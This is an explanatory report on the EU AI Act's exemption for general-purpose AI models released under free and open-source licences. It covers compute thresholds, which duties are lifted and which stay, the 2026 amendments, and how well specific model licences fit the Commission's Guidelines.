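# Open-source exemptions in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

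## The rules and ideas behind the exemption

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models can do many different jobs, and other companies build them into their own products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market has certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation. The exemption, set out in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), lifts some of these duties from developers who release their model under a free and open-source licence. It does not apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

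The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it later, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service. The Act now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

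The legislators explain in recital 102, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, why they treated open models more lightly. One reason is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. The other is that a developer who publishes a model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use, has already disclosed a good deal, so disclosure duties seem less necessary. This second reason explains the exemption better, because the legislators lifted mainly documentation duties and left others in place. It fits Article 54(6) less well, which spares developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there, because publishing weights does not give the authorities a contact in the EU.

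### Models, weights and degrees of openness

A general-purpose AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model and alter it.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the Guidelines") give a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if the developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even if it was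 trained with 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 still does.

A developer can let people use a model while keeping its weights on servers it owns or rents. Users send text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, change the model or shut the service down. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, train it further and share the result, and the developer has no technical means of recalling the copies.

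Under the AI Act, a free download can place a model on the market just as a paid service can, provided that the supply takes place "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act's duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider.

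People use the word "open" for very different kinds of release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence forbids some uses, such as commercial use. A model under a free and open-source licence is one that anyone may obtain, use, modify and distribute. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the developer made it and, with enough computing power, try to reproduce it. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points developers to the Model Openness Framework, which recommends permissive licences for a model's code, data and documentation.

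The exemption depends on the licence and on whether the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence therefore does not qualify. A developer who also publishes the training data gets no further relief. The European Commission explained in the Guidelines that open-source developers keep their duties on training data and copyright because an open-source release need not reveal much about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

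### Two tiers and the measure of training compute

Under the Act's first tier, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with the AI Office on its behalf. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Under the second tier, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that advanced if its training used more than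 10^25 operations.

Both figures refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For many language models the Guidelines allow a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, chiefly its weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

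Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12). That is about seven times the 10^23 test and roughly a fourteenth of 10^25, so the model would normally count as general-purpose without being presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider could claim the exemption if the model had a suitable licence.

A model's size alone does not determine whether it meets the compute threshold. The European Commission calculated that a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

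Providers may also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training one model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time. If the chips achieved half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the 8-billion-parameter example. Providers may use either method if they judge their estimate accurate to within 30%.

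Providers count compute somewhat differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, they count the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the upper one, they count cumulative compute, including, for instance, what they used to generate synthetic training data that they have not made public. A developer near 10^25 who relies on the simple formula alone may therefore underestimate its total.

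The exemption normally matters only for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a developer normally has no obligations under Chapter V, and above it, the exemption normally ends. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the range runs from about 1.1 billion to about 111 billion parameters. Many small research models fall below it. The Commission set the lower threshold higher than in its consultation draft, after dropping from its sample several models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research.

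### Other open-source provisions in the Act

The Act also favours open-source releases in Articles 2(12) and 25(4), and it is easy to confuse these provisions with the exemption for models.

Article 2(12) concerns AI systems. A system is a working product built around a model, such as a chatbot that adds its own interface and instructions to a language model. Under the consolidated wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 50 requires transparency from systems that talk to people or generate content, which includes most products built on a language model. The firm concludes that the exclusion reaches only systems with minimal or no risk, and these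 have no duties under the Act anyway. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot use Article 2(12) to escape Chapter V, because the provision refers only to systems.

Article 25(4) concerns suppliers to the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Maker and supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. It would therefore cover the developer of an open-source library for reading CVs, but not the developer of an open general-purpose model used in the same product.

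This is hard to reconcile with Article 53(2), which excuses the same developer from preparing documentation for companies that build on its model. As the rules are worded, a developer could owe the maker of a high-risk system, by contract, some of the information that it need not document for everyone else. It is also unclear how the two would form such a contract when the maker has only downloaded the weights. The problem is not yet pressing, because Article 25 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

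### Which texts bind

The rules come from texts with different legal weight. The articles of the Act are binding law. Recitals help to interpret the articles but create no duties. The Guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets the Act. The Commission accepts that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that departs from the Guidelines therefore breaks no law by doing so, but should expect to have to defend its interpretation.

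The ranking matters for the exemption because the articles are so brief. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not define "open-source", which leaves the Commission some flexibility. Recital 102 describes what a free and open-source licence should allow, but Orrick treats it as evidence of what the legislators intended rather than as law. The ranking matters even more for payment, which Article 53(2) does not mention. The condition that a provider must not monetise the model comes from recital 103, and the Guidelines spell it out. A provider who lost the exemption on this ground alone would have an arguable case in court.

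Providers can also use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their duties, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard would do that, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Dates and the 2026 amendment

| Date | Event |
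|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models, and the exemption, begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
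| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, apply in two stages |

The amending regulation is called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is part of a package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and it is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Articles 51 to 55. Its article-by-article list of changes goes straight from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6). The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official web page with the law as at 27 July 2026, shows no amendment marks, though the online edition it belongs to marks amended passages. The classification of systemic-risk models, the duties of both tiers and the exemption therefore keep their original wording. The 2027 deadline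 for older models also remains in place.

Some changes to related provisions do affect open releases. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and must publish an assessment of the code instead. The European Union also reworded Article 25(4) but kept its open-source exemption, which still excludes general-purpose models, and added breaches of that paragraph to the list of infringements that can lead to fines.

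The amendment also extended Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that could foreseeably produce it but lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5. An open-source licence may still affect what a provider has to do when users get around the safeguards. Under recital 12 of the amending regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account how the provider released it, such as by making it open source.

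## Duties that open models escape and duties they keep

Articles 53 and 54 place six duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the open-source exemption removes three of them. Providers of open models with systemic risk must meet all six, plus the risk duties in Article 55.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Open model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI) | Keep an up-to-date file on how it built, trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request | Lifted |
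| Information for firms building on the model (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | Give these firms an up-to-date account of the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements | Lifted |
| Authorised representative (Article 54) | Appoint a representative in the EU before release, if the provider is based elsewhere | Lifted |
| Copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Stays |
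| Summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Publish a summary that follows the AI Office's template | Stays |
| Cooperation (Article 53(3)) | Cooperate as necessary with the Commission and national authorities | Stays |

### What the lifted duties involve

The technical documentation is the most detailed of the three. Some of the information Annex XI requires is simple description, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The harder part is explaining how the provider made the model, including its training methods and main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must say where its data came from, how many data points there were, how it cleaned and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must also give the training compute, the training time, and the energy consumption, which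 it may estimate from the compute. The content should be appropriate to the model's size and risk profile, so a small developer can write a shorter file. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

Annex XII covers the information for companies that put the model into a product. The provider must tell them how the model works with outside hardware and software, which software versions it needs, how long its inputs can be, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data. The provider need not tell them about compute, energy or the reasons for its design choices, and it may protect trade secrets. But the information must be good enough for them to understand the model and meet their own duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must make it available without waiting to be asked.

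Under Article 54, a representative checks that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI file and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the file for ten years after release, and deals with the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Much of this work depends on the Annex XI file, which may help to explain why the legislators lifted the duty to draw up the file and the duty to appoint a representative together. Even without the file, though, a representative could have checked the copyright policy and the training summary.

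### Why the other duties remain

If an open release is as transparent as recital 102 assumes, a separate file for authorities or customers would mostly repeat what anyone can download. Recital 104 limits this argument for training data and copyright. Nobody can work out a list of training sources from a model's weights, so the legislators kept the two duties on these matters.

The copyright policy is largely about opt-outs. EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but rightsholders can reserve their rights under Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790. The provider must find and respect these reservations. The European Copyright Society pointed out in a January 2025 opinion, cited by the French open-source consultancy inno3 in *Open Source and AI*, that this is difficult at the scale of the web. The duty applies to any model placed on the EU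 market, wherever it was trained, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the public training summary to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The provider picks a broad size range for each type of data, names the large public datasets and describes any data it scraped, licensed, collected from users or generated with other models. It doesn't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

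For scraped data, the provider must identify its crawlers, say when it collected the data and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized enterprises list the top 5%, or the top 1,000. For a crawl of two million domains, that could mean 200,000 names for a large company and 1,000 for a small one. Eligibility for the shorter list depends on the provider's size, so a large company does not qualify by releasing a model openly.

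### A US non-profit's release

Suppose a US non-profit releases the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, trained on 15 trillion tokens, under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence probably qualifies, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

The non-profit may not count as a provider, because the duties apply only to supply in the course of a commercial activity. The guide cites two other texts on what counts as commercial, though neither settles the question for AI models. Under the Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, non-profits can carry out commercial activities, but occasional supplies by charities normally fall outside the term. Under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, supplying free and open-source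 software should not count as commercial if the maker does not monetise it.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act also excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The guide interprets this generously, to include development "primarily aimed" at releasing a scientific artefact. A non-profit that encourages companies to build products on its model would find it hard to show that research was its "sole" purpose.

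It would be safer for the non-profit to assume that it is a provider. The guide lists OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, another US non-profit, as an example of a partly exempt model. The non-profit would then have to:

- adopt a copyright policy that covers its datasets and any crawling of its own, even if it did all the training in the United States;
- complete the template, choosing "more than 10 trillion tokens" as the size of its text data and naming any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data for it;
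- publish the summary on its website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the day it places the model on the EU market, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, which includes answering formal requests for information.

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption needs no representative, no Annex XI file and no information pack for other companies. If it released the model before 2 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply with the remaining duties. The European Commission does not expect providers of these older models to retrain them where that is impossible, or to recover data records where that would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such gaps in the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

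The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) completed the template for Apertus 1.5, an open model trained on a similar amount of text. In its summary, the initiative reports a total of 17 trillion tokens from public datasets, mainly web documents in more than 1,000 languages. It also reports filtering the data to comply with robots.txt, the file in which website owners state what crawlers may visit.

Small open developers have generally written better summaries of their training content than the large companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz scored these summaries on up to 242 points in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By January 2026 they had found only four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta,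 Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's first summary for its Apertus model scored 93% for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33%.

These companies have since published summaries for at least some models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries in December 2026. European open projects ranked highest, while most summaries from the largest companies got a C or C+ for transparency. The lab also listed 46 models that it believed should have a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of IBM's Granite models.

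The scores partly reflect the kind of data a developer used. Bria, for instance, trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data. Still, the results suggest that a small organisation can manage this duty if it kept track of its data from the start.

### Can published weights replace documentation?

The argument in Recital 102 is convincing for some of the missing information. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture and count its parameters. With enough hardware, they can also run their own tests, including ones the developer never tried or chose not to publish. Outsiders can test a closed model only through the access its developer allows.

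The exemption also removes less information about evaluations than Article 53(1)(a) alone would imply. That article mentions evaluation results for every model, but Annex XI requires a detailed description of evaluation methods and results only for systemic-risk models. Independent testing has limits, however. A model trained on the questions in a public test may score well without being good at the underlying task, and outsiders may struggle to detect this without seeing the training data.

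The public documents may not show whether a large open model qualifies for the exemption. Estimating its training compute with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D requires the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D). The published weights reveal only P, and the training summary may not give D, because the template's highest size range is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A model with 70 billion parameters would use about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 11 trillion tokens and just over the 10^25 threshold if trained on 24 trillion, but the provider would tick the same box in both cases. The non-profit doesn't have this problem, because its model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

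The exemption also removes information about data. This is hard to reconcile with recital 104, because both of the documents it waives would have described the data in ways the summary does not have to. For example, the summary need not explain how the provider looked for biases, which an Annex XI file must do where applicable.

Published summaries can be even less detailed. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and that none listed the specific websites they had crawled.

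Recital 102 therefore describes some open developers much better than others. A developer that publishes its data and methods along with the weights leaves the authorities little to ask for, but one that publishes the weights and the required minimum while keeping its methods secret can get the same exemption.

### Firms that build on exempt models

The Act's high-risk duties fall on the company that makes the final product. In inno3's example, an open model ends up in a medical diagnostic device, and the device's maker, not the model's original developer, has to comply with the high-risk rules. Those rules cover data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness, among other things. According to Recital 101, companies in this position need to understand the model well, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations.

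A supplier without the exemption must give the device maker the information listed in Annex XII, but an exempt supplier doesn't have to give the maker anything beyond what it has published. The published material should still cover the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, because the European Commission counts these as part of the usage information a supplier must publish to be exempt. The maker is more likely to lack details on where the training data came from and how it was curated. If the device worked less well for one group of patients, the maker could measure the difference but might be unable to trace it to the training data. Orrick warns that users of open models may struggle to answer questions about training data or how the technology works, and that open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties and liabilities.

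Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The maker of the device could report a missing training summary, but not missing Annex XII information, because an exempt supplier does not have to provide it. A contract under Article 25(4) may eventually get the maker some of this information, although a company that has downloaded a free model has little bargaining power.

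When the law doesn't require documentation, a product's maker depends on what the model's developer chooses to document. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a document that describes a model and its limitations. The site hosts many small experiments, so the share is probably higher among models that companies would choose for products.

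Open weights also help the maker, which can test the model on confidential patient data without sending the data to anyone and keep the same version for as long as it likes. A customer of a closed service gets the Annex XII information but cannot inspect the model, which the provider may change. A company with experienced engineers may well prefer the open model, while a small company that cannot do its own testing has more reason to want the documentation.

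### What the AI Office can ask for

An exempt provider doesn't have to keep an Annex XI file, but it may still have to answer the Commission's questions. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It could ask the non-profit, for instance, how it estimated its training compute or handled copyright opt-outs. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission can fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

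Article 91 does not specify how far a provider must go to reconstruct records that it had no duty to keep. A sensible provider would therefore keep a short file with the compute calculation, the licence, the list of datasets and notes on opt-outs. It would need most of this for the copyright policy and training summary anyway. The AI Office can find out other things by downloading and testing the model.

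The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have checked how the Act classifies their models, drafted the necessary documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. His firm acts as a representative for such providers, so he has seen the process at first hand but also has a commercial interest in it. An exempt provider would have to explain why it has no representative or Annex XI file.

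The European Commission says that providers that do not follow the Code can expect more requests and should explain how their own measures ensure compliance, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The copyright chapter matters most for the non-profit, because the transparency chapter mainly concerns documentation that the non-profit does not have to produce.

### How much the relief is worth

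Orrick considers the exemption for models broader than the one for AI systems, but "still limited". According to inno3, the main burden on open developers is still to respect copyright and document their training data. That burden may grow, because in March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report recommending that courts presume a provider used a relevant protected work unless the provider has been fully transparent about its training data. In April, the French Senate passed a bill with a similar presumption. Under such rules, a poor training summary could also weaken a developer's position in a copyright case.

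The Hugging Face guide is more positive and argues that the exemption mainly removes requirements that would be redundant or impractical for open models. For example, a developer who has to inform the companies building on a model often doesn't know who they are if the weights are on a public site. Appointing a representative would also be a real expense for a small team outside the EU, because someone in the EU would have to do the checks and keep the file for ten years.

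The Guidelines give no figure for these savings. They are probably largest for small developers outside the EU that would otherwise have to pay for a representative and write the documentation from scratch. An EU-based laboratory that already publishes detailed technical reports saves much less, because it needs no representative and has already done much of the writing. The exemption also leaves developers with fewer duties to breach, which matters more to small ones because a fine can far exceed their budget. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a non-profit with a budget of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million.

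## What counts as a free and open-source licence

To qualify for this relief, a developer must choose a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Article 53(2) names these four rights without defining them, and recital 102 is not much clearer. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the provisions inconsistent and confusing. The recital first describes what a developer must publish for its model to count as transparent, then adds that a licence is free and open-source "also when" users may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model. The word "also" makes it unclear whether the recital sets one test or two alternatives. This ambiguity does not affect the exemption, because Article 53(2) requires both the licence and the publication.

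The European Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if it withholds any of the four rights, and the provider then loses the exemption (Guidelines, paragraphs 76 to 84).

### The four rights

Access means anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still verify users for safety or security reasons, provided it does not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. It should use the data it collects only for security, because otherwise the Commission may treat the data as a form of payment.

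The Commission defines use more strictly. The licence must guarantee that the original provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. Paragraph 80 allows only two kinds of condition, attribution (crediting the developer) and share-alike (passing on the model, or one's own version of it, under the same or comparable terms).

Modification is the right to alter the model freely. People exercise it when they train a model further on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

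The right to distribute lets users pass the model on, with or without changes. The developer may attach limited conditions, such as requiring users to credit the authors and keep their copyright notice.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that begin at a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain an additional licence;
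- a duty to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A developer can fail this test even if it earns nothing from its model. Suppose a university publishes a model with all its training data and code, but under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The university must write the full documentation unless the Act's exclusion for scientific research applies. A company that publishes its weights and the required minimum of information under the MIT licence does not have to, even though outsiders can learn far less about its model. Recital 102's economic argument, unlike its argument about transparency, can explain this result, because a ban on commercial use limits what the model can contribute to innovation and growth.

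Paragraph 84 adds an exception to the general requirement that a licence permit use for any purpose. A licence may include specific safety terms that reasonably restrict use in applications or domains where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. Orrick regards this exception as a significant addition to the definition of use in paragraph 80.

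### Share-alike terms and closed versions

Under paragraph 82, people who modify a model should be able to distribute the result under different terms, including proprietary ones. Share-alike terms prevent this, but paragraph 80 allows them.

Suppose a medical software company trains an open model further and wants to sell copies of the new version under a closed licence. An MIT licence on the original model allows this, but a share-alike licence requires the company to give its customers the same rights it received. The MIT licence clearly fits paragraph 82, while the share-alike licence seems to contradict it.

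The Commission avoids the contradiction by making paragraph 82 apply "without prejudice to" the restrictions that paragraph 80 accepts. Slaughter and May conclude that a provider may require modified versions to use the same or compatible terms, and that a licence permitting closed versions also counts as open source. Recital 102 supports this reading, since it expressly allows a licence to require "identical or comparable terms of distribution". Paragraph 82 probably still rules out other ways of controlling modified versions, such as requiring the original developer's approval before publication.

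It is less clear whether a licence qualifies if its share-alike term applies to online services. The GNU Affero General Public License, a software licence, requires people who modify a program and let others use it over a network to offer those users the source code. A company that runs a modified model behind an API does not distribute the weights, so a similar term for models would be a condition on use. In paragraph 80, the Commission says only that share-alike terms "could include" a duty triggered by distributing the model, which does not rule out other triggers. A cautious developer would still choose a licence whose conditions apply only to distribution.

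### How existing licences compare

Many developers use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both originally written for ordinary software. Others write their own terms. The table includes clauses from Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). It also covers two licences from the Chinese company Moonshot AI: the *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 and the licence for K2's successor, *Kimi-K3*.

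The other two examples are Google's terms for Gemma 3 and the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covered early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. OpenRAIL-M is a "responsible AI" licence, which lets people share and alter a model but bans a list of harmful uses.

| Licence | Clause | Likely result under the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright and permission notices | Qualifies |
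| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files; anyone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence | Qualifies |
| Llama 4 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Fails |
| Llama 4 | No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Fails |
| Llama 4 | Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy | Doubtful, because some bans have little to do with safety |
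| Llama 4 | Products must display "Built with Llama"; models trained with Llama or its outputs must have names beginning with "Llama" | Display probably acceptable as attribution; naming rule uncertain |
| Gemma 3 | Users must follow Google's prohibited use policy and pass it on | Doubtful, for the same reason as Llama's policy |
| Gemma 3 | Google may restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the terms | Acceptable at most where the underlying ban is |
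| OpenRAIL-M | Users must respect a list of banned uses and pass it on | Uncertain; depends on each ban |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" | Probably qualifies |
| Kimi K3 | Larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement for commercial use | Fails |
| Mistral's modified MIT | No rights for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Fails |

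A single disqualifying clause in a licence rules out the exemption, even if the other terms allow broad use. The Hugging Face guide describes MIT and OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, as likely to qualify.

Llama's user threshold is almost the same as the one in the Commission's example. Meta counts a company's users only once, in the month before the release, so the clause affects only a few companies that were already very large by then. The Commission makes no allowance for this. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same threshold. The guide lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as not exempt.

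The Llama 4 use policy, reproduced in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, excludes the EU from Meta's licence for multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. People domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, receive no rights to these models, although they may use products that contain them. The licence therefore does not give access to "anyone interested". Meta attributed the exclusion to regulatory uncertainty, according to The Decoder.

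Llama's terms were controversial before the Guidelines appeared. The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, accused Meta of "open washing" in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Members of the European Parliament took up the complaint in *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), a letter to the Commission available on the Initiative's website. They wrote that Parliament had added the exemption for AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. They objected that Meta made highly successful companies negotiate a special licence and forbade people to train other AI systems with Llama. The second objection does not apply to Llama 4, whose licence allows such training if the new model's name starts with "Llama".

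Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify. A company that crosses its user threshold only has to display the model's name and does not need another licence. This resembles attribution, although a prominent label on a product is more intrusive than a credit in a text file. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Stef reported that some people considered the clause incompatible with the Open Source Definition. Duan (2025) replied that it was also ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether a company must display the name if it uses Kimi only to clean the training data for its own model.

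The terms for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, are stricter. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group earns more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. Internal use is free, as the newsletter Interconnected explains. The Guidelines list this kind of separate commercial licence as disqualifying. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may well count as a systemic-risk model, in which case it could not qualify for the exemption under any licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* also has a custom licence, so a company that moves to a newer Kimi model needs to check the terms again.

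Mistral, a French company, was less careful with its wording when it called its coding model Devstral 2 "open-source and permissively licensed" in *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025). VentureBeat points out that companies above the revenue limit need a commercial licence even to use the model internally. The limit also applies to modified versions supplied by others. The Commission's examples mention user thresholds but not revenue thresholds, though this hardly helps Mistral, because its licence denies larger companies all four rights.

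The exemption applies to individual models, so only some of a company's models may qualify. Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0, and did the same with Mistral Small 4, according to The Decoder. It used a modified MIT licence again for *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). Because Mistral is based in the EU, it loses only the relief from documentation when it uses a restrictive licence.

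### The dispute over safety restrictions

The Open Source Definition forbids licences that restrict the use of a program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or weapons research. The Initiative kept this principle when it published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. As Kazeeva explains, people must be able to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The Commission would therefore consider a licence that relies on paragraph 84 free and open-source, but the Initiative would not.

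The Initiative had raised a similar objection to early drafts of the Code of Practice, which would have required developers to adopt acceptable use policies and prohibit certain uses. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, it wrote that open-source developers could not have implemented these requirements. According to a post on the Initiative's forum, the third draft, from March 2025, made the policies optional. Paragraph 84 is a milder problem because it permits restrictions without requiring them, so developers can still choose Apache 2.0.

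Other open-source advocates have rejected use policies in principle. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, agreed in an interview with Tech Monitor that such policies are incompatible with open-source licensing, which by default lets anyone use code for any purpose. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, argued that licences need not forbid crimes because criminal law already does. Both statements predate the Guidelines, but their reasoning applies equally to paragraph 84.

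Perens's argument is strongest for uses that are already illegal. A licence will not deter someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and banning that use in the licence adds little to the criminal law. The argument is weaker for dangerous uses that are legal, or for uses that are illegal only in some countries. A company with a reputation and assets to lose has reason to obey a licence that bans, say, predicting from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime. Such a term gives the developer some influence over law-abiding users even after it has published the weights.

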